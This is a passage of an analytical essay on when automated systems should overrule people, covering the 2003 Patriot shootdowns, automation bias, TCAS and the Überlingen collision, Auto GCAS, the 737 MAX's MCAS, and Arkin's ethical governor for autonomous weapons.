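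After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launcher fired. They kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. In April a false ballistic missile appeared on the screens, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted the launchers prepared, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries under him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

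The standby order was a human override, added after a fatal mistake to prevent another. It failed because a command that meant "get ready" in one mode meant "fire" in the other. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight, and thought the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

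Patriot's record in 2003 shows how a precise system can still be dangerous. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days.

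Two wrong shots in 41,000 sorties is a low error rate, about one per 20,000, though this figure is rough because no battery saw every flight and some flights passed several batteries. Yet *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts only 11 engagements by American units, and two of those (18%) hit friendly aircraft. As with Oko's alarms, real targets were so rare that even a very low error rate made mistakes a large share of the shots. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had shot down all of them, the same two mistakes would have made up about 0.2% of engagements.

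The Defense Science Board similarly argued that Patriot's largely automatic procedures, and the training to trust its software, would have suited heavy missile attacks but not a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Someone has to notice which kind of war it is and set the system accordingly, and in 2003 nobody did so in time. The board asked for more operator control and for protected corridors for returning aircraft. It also asked for repairs to the encrypted friend-or-foe equipment, which nobody had fixed despite its poor performance in many exercises. The repairs and corridors would have made mistakes less likely whether or not a person had the final say.

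### Automation bias

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted a wrong classification, which is an example of automation bias. The term also covers overlooking something because the machine did not flag it. Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defence centre, complained of an "absolute trust in automation" among Patriot crews and asked Hawley's laboratory to explain it.

Hawley traced the 2003 Patriot shootdowns to decisions people had made years earlier. Tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but developers didn't fully fix the problem and the crews' training didn't cover it. That training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The crews lacked Petrov's inside knowledge of his system, and the Army had taught them that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

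Automation bias explains the Vincennes shootdown less well. The crew trusted one machine reading too much, the military code that appeared briefly, but they then disregarded the correct altitude on their own consoles. Their main error was trusting each other, and a remedy for automation bias, such as teaching crews to be sceptical of their displays, could have made that worse.

Experiments can separate these influences better than accident reports. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, published by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in 2024, describes an experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the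 tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, participants' self-confidence, and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent also made a difference.

The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the results can't show how often a trained crew would defer with a minute to decide. But they make it doubtful that a short introduction to AI would protect anyone from deferring too readily, because it might move people from mild distrust into the group that defers most. This matters for any system in which people approve a computer's suggestions, including the Maven and Lavender target lists described in a later section.

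### Bainbridge's ironies

In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a short paper mainly about industrial plants. She pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator is left with the other tasks, which tend to be the hardest, and with the job of monitoring the machine.

People cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Vane described his crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Designers can add an alarm to alert the operator, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

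Taking over from an automatic system is harder still, because skills fade without use and an operator who has not been controlling the process knows little about its current state. Operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest spending on training.

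She also saw a difficulty that better training would not remove. If engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether a result looks acceptable. The Tornado's classification as a missile did look acceptable, because its symbol met every criterion for one and the screen gave the crew little other information.

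The shootdowns support much of this. In a briefing after the war, the Army admitted that Patriot control officers had lost some of the skills needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). It blamed 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, so automation was not the only cause. On the Vincennes, one operator pressed the button to request a guidance radar more than 20 times without result, because the officer above him had not completed the authorisation. That officer kept pressing "engage" while the system was prompting him to select a weapon. He was inexperienced, and Crist noted that he had qualified only through on-the-job training.

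Removing the operator works only if the machine can do the tasks left to that person, and in these cases it could not. Someone who favours full automation can accept everything Bainbridge wrote and argue for removal on the grounds that, if people cannot watch or take over well, keeping them is expensive and gives false comfort. But Patriot's computer would have misclassified the Tornado with or without a crew, and without one there would have been no chance, however slim, that somebody would wait.

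### What a veto is worth

A person with a veto helps only to the extent that they catch the machine's mistakes, and they can also block correct shots. As an invented example, suppose a system wrongly marks 20 friendly aircraft as missiles. A sceptical crew that catches 90% of such errors lets two be shot down, while a crew trained to trust the system might catch 10% and let 18 be shot down. But if the sceptical crew also hesitates too long over one real missile in ten, it would let through about one missile in an attack of nine, and that missile could hit a camp full of soldiers. Real crews face this trade-off, which gave commanders a reason to teach Patriot crews to engage early.

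Crews can avoid some of this trade-off if they have information that the computer lacks. The British board thought that a better view of the surrounding airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. A second person looking at the same symbol would have added much less. The Vincennes already had the information on board, but it needed someone whose job was to check the altitude before the captain fired. Crowe recommended roughly this when he proposed that an officer confirm reports that change the situation just as the captain is about to shoot.

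Both sets of investigators also wanted more demanding training. Fogarty proposed exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners near others flying like attackers. According to Hawley, the Defense Science Board wanted simulations containing "unbriefed surprises". Hawley worked on such changes for years after the shootdowns. By 2017 he had become less optimistic about using highly automated weapons safely, and he suspected that the technology was the easiest part to fix.

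## Aircraft systems that overrule pilots and controllers

Aviation provides the best evidence for letting machines overrule people. Since 2003, international rules have required airline pilots to follow a collision-avoidance computer even when an air traffic controller orders the opposite, and some fighter jets now take control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, clearly show the danger.

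### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a computer that airliners carry as a last defence against mid-air collisions. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. TCAS uses the delay and direction of each reply to calculate where the other aircraft is and how fast the gap is closing.

The alarm depends on time rather than distance, because a fast jet ten miles away can be more urgent than a slow one at five. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU, describes the steps. At cruising altitude, TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" when the aircraft are 48 seconds from their closest point. If they are still on course to pass too close when 35 seconds remain, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as "climb, climb". The two computers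 coordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The design assumes that each pilot starts the manoeuvre within five seconds.

TCAS doesn't move the controls. It can overrule a controller only if the pilots follow it, which depends on their rules and training.

### The Überlingen collision

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were converging near the German town of Überlingen, both at about 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was handling both planes while also directing a delayed Airbus from the next desk, on a different frequency. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his radar screen, and nothing on the screen indicated that it was off. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but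 could not reach Zurich by phone.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller orders a descent | |
| 36 | Crew starts down; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; crew complies |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports its descent; controller does not notice |
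| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

On the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, and the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying pulled back on the control column. Then the controller, who knew nothing of the TCAS instruction, repeated his order to descend, and the pilot pushed the column forward again. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

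The BFU concluded that the controller's order, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed below it. TCAS would also have prevented the collision if both crews had followed its instructions. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

The best argument for giving TCAS priority is that it coordinates the two crews by giving them complementary instructions at the same moment. A rule that always favoured the controller would be just as consistent, but a controller may be looking at another screen and normally instructs one crew at a time.

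TCAS could in principle have reversed its instructions once the Tupolev's crew disobeyed. The version on board allowed a reversal only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, among other conditions. The two aircraft were descending at similar rates and stayed too close in altitude for a reversal. The designers had set these limits to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less. Version 7.1 later improved the reversal logic. A European Union (2025) regulation requires larger turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry that version or a newer system, ACAS Xa.

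### The rule that changed

Before the crash, the rules on TCAS contradicted one another. In 1997 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had circulated a training guideline telling pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller, and ICAO (2002) reminded governments of this two months after the collision. But ICAO's operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The Tupolev's manual described following controllers' instructions and keeping visual watch as the most important ways to avoid a collision. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, and Russian pilots did the practical part of their training aboard an aircraft on the ground, without a simulator.

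The same problem had arisen earlier, on 31 January 2001, when two wide-body airliners nearly collided over Japan and some of the people on board were injured. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) notes that in both incidents a controller's instruction conflicted with TCAS and pilots manoeuvred against the TCAS instruction.

The new text in ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2003) tells pilots to follow a TCAS resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and not to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Pilots may depart from the advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, and stall, windshear and ground-proximity warnings take precedence over it. The text also kept the sentence about judgement and full authority, so an advisory overrides the controller but does not fully bind the pilot. The BFU doubted that this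 discretion was much use, since a pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give."

The BFU also recommended that aircraft automatically transmit TCAS instructions to the ground, so that controllers would not depend on a pilot finding time to report them. An existing rule barred controllers from interfering once a pilot had made that report, but it couldn't help a controller who had not heard one.

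TCAS still depends on the other aircraft having a working transponder. In 2006 a business jet whose transponder had stopped working collided with a Boeing 737 over Brazil. Both aircraft carried TCAS, but it could not protect them. All 154 people on the Boeing died.

### Taking the controls before impact

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) goes further than TCAS by flying the aircraft itself. It protects against *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often because of disorientation, distraction or unconsciousness. The system combines satellite positioning with a digital map of the terrain, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an emergency recovery began now. When that path comes within a safety margin of the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright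 and pulls up.

A simplified calculation shows how late the system can act. An aircraft that dives at speed *v* and angle γ, then pulls up with net acceleration *a*, loses *v*²(1 − cos γ)/*a* in height before it levels off. For a jet diving at 250 metres per second and 30 degrees, with a net acceleration of four times gravity, that is about 215 metres. If the jet first takes one second to roll upright, it loses another 125 metres. The recovery therefore takes about 340 metres of height, which the jet would cover in less than three seconds if it kept diving, and the system must act at that height plus a margin.

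A warning that relied on the pilot would have to come earlier, at about 590 metres if he needed two seconds to notice it and respond. A pilot diving on a target and planning to pull out at 450 metres would then hear it on every attack, and might learn to ignore it or switch it off. A system that flies the recovery itself can wait until almost the last moment, when a pilot in control would normally have pulled up already. This is the main way Auto GCAS avoids nuisance activations. Its engineers ranked doing no harm first, not getting in the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third.

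During development and testing, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. This is good evidence that the recovery works, but weaker evidence of how often the system would interrupt a pilot in combat. Pilots can override it, according to Defence Blog. Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* explains that on the F-35A, the system prompts the pilot first and takes temporary control only if the pilot does not respond.

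On 5 May 2016 an F-16 pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre. He could not have responded to a warning, but the system rolled the aircraft upright and saved him. *Fruits of Labor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the rescue and his later meeting with some of the engineers and test pilots who had worked on the system.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. This is the highest published count, but the current total may be higher because the page is undated. AFRL attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to controlled flight into terrain and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of those accidents. The count of saves is better evidence than the 98% figure, which is a claim about what the system can do, made by a laboratory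 that helped develop it.

### MCAS and the 737 MAX

Boeing's Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) also moved an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilots. Larger engines had made the 737 MAX unstable in rare conditions, and Boeing relied on MCAS to counter this without applying for a new type certificate or requiring more pilot training (Albright, 2019, *Case Study*). When the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS was meant to respond to too high an angle by turning the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

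MCAS, the automated flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, took its reading from one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. According to Keneally's *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash* (2019), mechanics had fitted a replacement sensor with an undetected error of 21 degrees before Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018. The sensor on the other side gave a very different reading. Fortune (2018) reports that the stall warning shook the captain's control column but not the copilot's.

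The crew retracted the flaps, which allowed MCAS to activate and push the nose down. The captain raised the nose with an electric switch on his control column, but after about five seconds MCAS pushed it down again because the false reading had not changed. He countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were too brief to offset it. The aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

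Boeing had assumed, in line with US guidance, that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. On this assumption, it rated an MCAS malfunction as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". But the Lion Air crew had to deal with several warnings at once while trying to counteract MCAS, a system Boeing had not told pilots about.

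The same aircraft had nearly crashed on its previous flight. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) describes how an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew work through the problem. The captain then used two switches to cut power to the motor that moves the tail, and the aircraft landed safely. The human override therefore worked, though the crew had extra help. The airline let the aircraft fly again without fixing the sensor.

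On 10 March 2019, a false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. By then Boeing had told pilots about the cut-out switches, and the crew used them. They also had to raise the nose by turning a wheel by hand, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. They switched the power back on to use the electric motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, which brought the total for the two crashes to 346.

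Indonesia's investigators blamed more than the software. Their final report contained 89 findings and named no single cause (Bellamy, 2019), and AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) describes a chain that included poor maintenance and weak crew coordination. Still, better pilots would have been a poor substitute for a second sensor reading. Suppose a sensor gives a falsely high reading on 1 in 100,000 flights, and airlines make a million flights a year. One sensor would trigger MCAS wrongly ten times a year. If two sensors had to agree, and failed independently, that would happen about once in 10,000 years. Real sensors can fail together, for instance if both freeze, so the true benefit would be smaller.

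Boeing's revision of MCAS kept the automatic intervention but made a mistaken one much easier to survive. The software now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches MCAS off if they disagree. Two sensors can't show which one is wrong, but this hardly matters because the pilots can fly without MCAS. The system acts only once each time both sensors show a high angle of attack, and pilots can counter it by pulling on the control column.

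### The checklist on Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst a few minutes after take-off from Singapore with 469 people on board. Fragments of a turbine disc punctured the left wing and cut wiring, which damaged the fuel, hydraulic and braking systems, among others. The monitoring computer displayed dozens of fault messages, with steps for the crew to take. The crew needed about 50 minutes to work through them.

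The crew followed most of the messages but questioned the fuel steps. The aircraft became unbalanced as the left wing lost fuel, and the standard remedy is to move fuel from the heavier side to the lighter one. One of the pilots had gone into the cabin and seen fluid streaming from the left wing. The crew decided not to transfer fuel because it could have fed the leak, and they did not know which pipes and valves still worked.

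The crew were also sceptical of the landing calculation. When they first entered the faults into the software that calculates landing distance, it produced no solution. They rechecked the entries and removed those that assumed a wet runway, since the runway in Singapore was dry. The software then showed that they could stop with about 100 metres to spare. Before landing, they tested how the aircraft handled at low speed, because no procedure covered so much damage at once. They landed and nobody was hurt.

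A computer that had carried out every step automatically might have pumped fuel into a leaking wing. The engineers had written each procedure for a particular fault, and a sensible step could become dangerous when several faults occurred together. But the case doesn't show that a normal crew would have done as well, because five pilots were in the cockpit that day, including two extra captains there for a routine check. The electronic flight controls also helped by keeping the damaged aircraft manageable, and the computer messages contained much of the information the crew needed.

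The Qantas crew were right to question their instructions because they had nearly two hours and had seen damage that the computer could not detect. The Tupolev crew, who were wrong to disregard TCAS, had 36 seconds and no good information about the Boeing beyond what TCAS was already using.

### When an automatic override works

Five conditions explain most of the difference between these systems' records. Each is a matter of degree. The last column applies them to a weapon that attacks people without human approval.

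| Condition | TCAS | Auto GCAS | MCAS in 2018 | Automatic attack on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers can specify the hazard in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in part |
| Everyone affected shares one goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independent sensors check the danger | Partly | Partly | No | Possible |
| A person has too little time | Usually | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| A wrong intervention costs little | Usually | Usually | No | No |

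An automated system can only detect hazards that someone has specified in advance. For Auto GCAS, the hazard is a predicted flight path that meets the ground. The Qantas aircraft suffered a combination of damage that nobody had specified, so an automatic response would have been risky even with good sensors.

When people share a goal, nobody has to weigh one person's interests against another's. Both crews at Überlingen wanted to avoid a collision, and an unconscious pilot wants to live. If TCAS had to choose which of two aircraft to save, calculating their paths correctly would not be enough to settle the choice.

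A system's sensors should be able to check one another, which the original MCAS did not allow. The system should also be independent of whatever it backs up. TCAS does not rely on the controller's radar screen, so it worked when his warning display did not. But each aircraft has only one TCAS computer, and both TCAS and the controller rely on altitudes from the same transponders, so a wrong altitude can mislead both.

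By the same reasoning as in Petrov's case, an automatic system should intervene when the probability that the danger is real exceeds *W*/(*W* + *M*), where *W* is the harm of a wrong intervention and *M* is the harm of failing to act when needed. If a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a needless pull-up, Auto GCAS should act once the probability of a crash exceeds about 1 in 10,000. In practice, its designers also need to keep needless pull-ups rare so that pilots don't switch it off. MCAS's designers treated *W* as small because they expected pilots to correct a mistake within seconds. When pilots could not, one wrong intervention could destroy the aircraft.

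### Applying the conditions to an attack

Weapons that shoot down incoming missiles come closest to meeting the conditions. Designers can describe a missile's speed and path, the crew all want to stop it, and they may have only seconds to act. Destroying an object misidentified as a missile does little harm if the object is debris, but it kills people if the object is an aircraft, as happened in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. The same gun may therefore meet the last condition on a warship in an empty ocean but not near an airport. Protected flight corridors, which the Pentagon's advisers requested after the shootdowns, reduce the expected harm from a mistake without changing the weapon.

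The case for automating attacks on people is much weaker than the case for aircraft systems that overrule pilots and controllers. A designer can specify a uniform or a rifle, but not every form that surrender might take. The person under attack doesn't share the attacker's goal, and proportionality requires even the attackers to balance military advantage against harm to civilians. A soldier under fire has little time to decide, but a planner choosing which building to bomb next week usually has enough.

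A weapon could use independent sensors, such as radar and a camera, but an opponent can try to fool both. A fighter pilot may also copy an airliner's transponder code. By contrast, TCAS works because aircraft broadcast their altitude to avoid a collision, and nobody disguises the terrain that Auto GCAS is built to avoid.

The hardest condition to meet concerns the harm a mistake causes. If killing a civilian by mistake is ten times as bad as failing to hit a lawful target, the formula permits an attack only when the probability that the target is lawful is above 91%. A machine might reach that level more often than a tired soldier does. But a mistaken killing cannot be undone, whereas an aircraft that pulls up needlessly can return to its course.

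A defender of automation could fairly argue that irreversible mistakes don't rule out automatic attacks, because soldiers' mistakes are just as permanent and the right comparison is between error rates. But the success of TCAS and Auto GCAS does little to support the defender's case. Those systems can act on slight evidence partly because their mistakes usually do little harm, whereas a weapon that attacked on equally slight evidence would kill a great many of the wrong people.

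The case for automation is stronger when the override cancels an attack. A guided bomb could be designed to steer itself into an empty field whenever its camera picture stopped matching the target, a manoeuvre an F-15E crew performed by hand over Serbia in 1999. A mistake would usually only waste the bomb. Such a system could still lead to deaths if it cancelled a shot at an incoming missile, and an enemy might learn to trigger it. For most planned strikes, though, the attackers could try again another day.

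## Arkin's design for a weapon that checks the law before firing

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed software to prevent an autonomous weapon from carrying out attacks that would break the law of war. He called it an *ethical governor*, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The US Army funded the research, and *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype. Arkin also makes the broader claim that a weapon with such a governor could obey the law better than soldiers do.

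### How the governor tests an attack

The governor sits between the software that controls the robot and the hardware that fires its weapons. When the control software sends a command to attack, the governor either passes the command on or replaces it with one that harms nobody.

Arkin's design works from written rules that prohibit or require an action. Each rule has a plain description for the operator and a logical formula for the computer. The formula for protecting cultural property is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", so the prohibition applies when the weapon has identified a target near a cultural landmark. Rules from the law of war stay in a permanent store, which nobody can change without two-key permission. Rules of engagement, a commander's orders about when to use force, go into a temporary store for each mission.

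A proposed attack has to pass four tests:

1. The weapon must have identified the target with enough certainty. The sensor software gives each target a class, such as combatant, and a figure for how certain it is. Planners set the minimum figure before the mission.
2. No prohibition may apply. A single one blocks the attack.
3. At least one obligation must apply, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. Arkin's team did not think it enough for the law to permit a killing.
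4. The weapon must be able to destroy the target without causing more civilian harm than its importance allows.

Requiring an obligation means that somebody must have ordered each kind of attack, but it makes no allowance for mercy. If the orders are to attack enemy soldiers, the governor will let the weapon kill Horowitz's combatant, who seems about to surrender. Once he has surrendered, the algorithm treats him as a non-combatant and signals friendly forces to take him prisoner, but another part of the system must first detect the surrender.

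To limit civilian harm, the governor searches through weapons and firing positions. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and discards any position from which firing would break a prohibition, such as one where the blast would reach a hospital. For each remaining position, it estimates the deaths and the damage to buildings, and it keeps the position with the least harm. If that harm is still too great, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, it cancels the attack.

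### What the team simulated

Arkin's team tried the governor on a simulated drone whose control software attacked every enemy it identified. In one test, the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack under the rule on cultural property. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, trace this scenario to a 2006 news report that the American military had also declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

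In the other test, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a position from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The convoy had a priority of 2 out of 5, which allowed a low level of civilian harm, so the governor permitted the attack.

The published search stops at the first weapon that meets the limit, so the governor never evaluated the drone's four Hellfire missiles. In the simulation, each missile had a 20% chance of destroying a small convoy, compared with 90% for the bomb, but it endangered civilians within 20 feet instead of 2,000. If the shots were independent, firing all four would have worked about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). A commander who took the duty of precaution seriously might have accepted the lower chance to reduce the risk to the people in the taxi. The designers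 could make the search compare every weapon, but they would then have to decide how much military success to give up for each life saved.

The weapon statistics and the limits on civilian harm were hypothetical, and the team did not build a weapon. It assumed that sensors would eventually be able to tell combatants from civilians and attach a level of certainty to each identification. Much of the critics' doubt is about that assumption. Hyman, a science and technology writer, reports that Arkin got little or no feedback from the Defense Department and could not say whether the department would use the design.

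### The responsibility adviser and the override

Arkin's team designed a second component, the *responsibility adviser*, to make sure that a person answers for what the weapon does. Before a mission, the operator logs in with a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training. They choose a mission that a commander has approved, then accept each obligation in turn after reading it and news reports of relevant past cases. The program then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

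The team had built only part of this. In a small test, an experimenter played a new user, and the program displayed the right rules for the cemetery and for a scenario based on a video from an Apache helicopter. In the video, the crew shoots three insurgents who are planting a bomb, and the pilot is then told to kill the wounded one. The test showed that the screens worked, but not that reading them would change what anyone did, and an operator who has to accept the same list every morning may stop reading it.

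People can override the governor's decision to fire or not to fire. One operator can stop an attack immediately. If the governor has blocked an attack, the program lists every rule that firing would break, and two people must each enter a code to proceed. The program then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues let people override a block because the philosopher Michael Walzer had argued that an "imminent catastrophe" might justify overriding the laws of war, and they wanted only people to make that choice.

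They also suggested that leaving this option out might be wiser, since the system could then err only by not firing. This is true of the override, but the weapon would still fire at a civilian if its sensors mistook him for a combatant.

The design defines the override as a switch that reverses whatever the governor has decided, which would be dangerous if programmers implemented it literally. Suppose an operator sees a child near the target and reverses the governor's permission to fire. If the governor then detects the child and withdraws permission, the switch would turn that refusal back into permission. The two-code requirement might prevent this, but a stop button that always meant "do not fire" would be safer. The order that led to the Patriot shootdown of an American F/A-18 in 2003 had a similar flaw, because its effect depended on the system's mode.

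In a later paper for the United Nations, Arkin wrote that "at the highest level, a human is still in the loop", because a person must give the weapon its mission. As the terms are usually used, a person who approves only the mission is at most "on the loop".

### Whether machines could behave better than soldiers

Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that a weapon needs only to behave better than soldiers do, because fewer civilians would then die. He does not claim that it could behave perfectly. A machine need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It does not get angry or frightened, and it need not suffer from the "scenario fulfillment" that Navy specialists suspected on the Vincennes. If it worked alongside soldiers, it might also report their crimes.

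Arkin's main evidence about soldiers comes from a US Army mental-health survey of troops in Iraq. It covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between August and October 2006, according to *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (2007). The figures on torture below come from the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, and the others come from Arkin.

| Survey finding | Soldiers | Marines |
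|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a fellow service member | 41% | 44% |
| Did not agree that they would report a colleague who injured or killed an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

JURIST's *Pentagon troop survey finds abusing Iraqi non-combatants broadly accepted* (2007) reports that about 10% of the troops surveyed said they had mistreated non-combatants or damaged property unnecessarily. Soldiers with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels. This finding supports Arkin most directly, since a machine doesn't get angry.

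The survey is weaker evidence for the rest of his argument. It mostly measured attitudes, and the mistreatment it counted included kicking people and breaking their belongings. An armed drone would not do these things, but it also would not replace the soldiers who search houses. To compare soldiers with the machine, Arkin needs to know how often soldiers shot people unlawfully, which the survey does not show. He also had no error rate for the machine, because nobody had built it.

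Even a low average error rate could hide a serious risk. One soldier who is willing to shoot a prisoner does not make the rest of his unit willing, but a faulty rule about surrender would be present in every copy of the weapon. Engineers who found the fault could also correct every copy, whereas an army has to train each soldier. The U.S. Army responded to the survey by adding battlefield ethics to its training, according to its *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*.

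The most important weakness is that an army could use the governor without making the weapon autonomous. Arkin's team planned for a version in which a person controls the weapon directly, and the governor warns of violations and requires a second pull of the trigger. An angry soldier might pull it twice, but the army could instead require both the soldier and the governor to approve each attack. Suppose each wrongly approves 10% of unlawful attacks, and their mistakes are independent. Together they would let through 1%. If each also wrongly rejects 10% of lawful attacks, they would block 19% of those, which could cost soldiers' lives. Automation bias would make their mistakes less independent, reducing the benefit. Still, the evidence that soldiers sometimes behave badly supports giving the machine a veto at least as strongly as it supports removing the person.

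### The weight that no sensor reports

Proportionality is harder for the governor to apply than the rule about cemeteries. Suppose an attack would bring 10 units of military gain, and planners expect it to kill 3 civilians. The attack is lawful if each death counts as 3 units of harm, for a total of 9, but unlawful if each counts as 4, for a total of 12. The result changes at 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3 units per death.

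| Civilian deaths expected | Each death weighs 3 | Each death weighs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6: allowed | 8: allowed |
| 3 | 9: allowed | 12: forbidden |
| 4 | 12: forbidden | 16: forbidden |

With better sensors, planners can find out which row they are in. A camera might show that one of the three people has left the building, which would make the attack lawful at either weight. But someone still has to choose whether a death should weigh 3 or 4, because no camera can show that. The gain of 10 units is also partly a judgment, because it depends on what the commander is trying to achieve. The law forbids "excessive" harm, which need not mean any harm greater than the gain, so someone must also decide how much harm is excessive.

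The prototype allowed no civilian harm for a target of priority 1, a low level for priority 2, a medium level for priorities 3 and 4, and a high level for priority 5. Whoever set those limits and assigned the convoy its priority had largely decided whether the weapon was allowed to kill the people in the taxi.

It does not follow that people should make each decision on the spot. A commander also has to weigh the deaths, and may do so differently when he is tired or has just lost a friend. A written limit is at least consistent, and lawyers can criticise it before anyone dies. But it has to be right for situations its authors have not seen. If the enemy is about to sign a ceasefire, destroying a convoy may be worth almost nothing, and someone has to lower the convoy's priority in time.

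### Whether anyone can write moral judgment down

The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgment. They reasoned that a weapon could do so only if moral judgment were *codifiable*, or reducible to a complete list of principles, and that it is not. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015) sets out their argument.

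They draw on philosophers such as John McDowell, who held that however subtle a set of moral rules is, applying it mechanically will sometimes seem wrong. Arkin's rule on cultural property, for example, would stop the weapon from attacking a mortar crew shelling a refugee camp from inside a cemetery. A programmer could add an exception for enemies who are firing, but it would also cover soldiers firing a salute over a grave, so it would need an exception of its own. A computer can store a very long list of exceptions, but McDowell's claim implies that no list would be complete.

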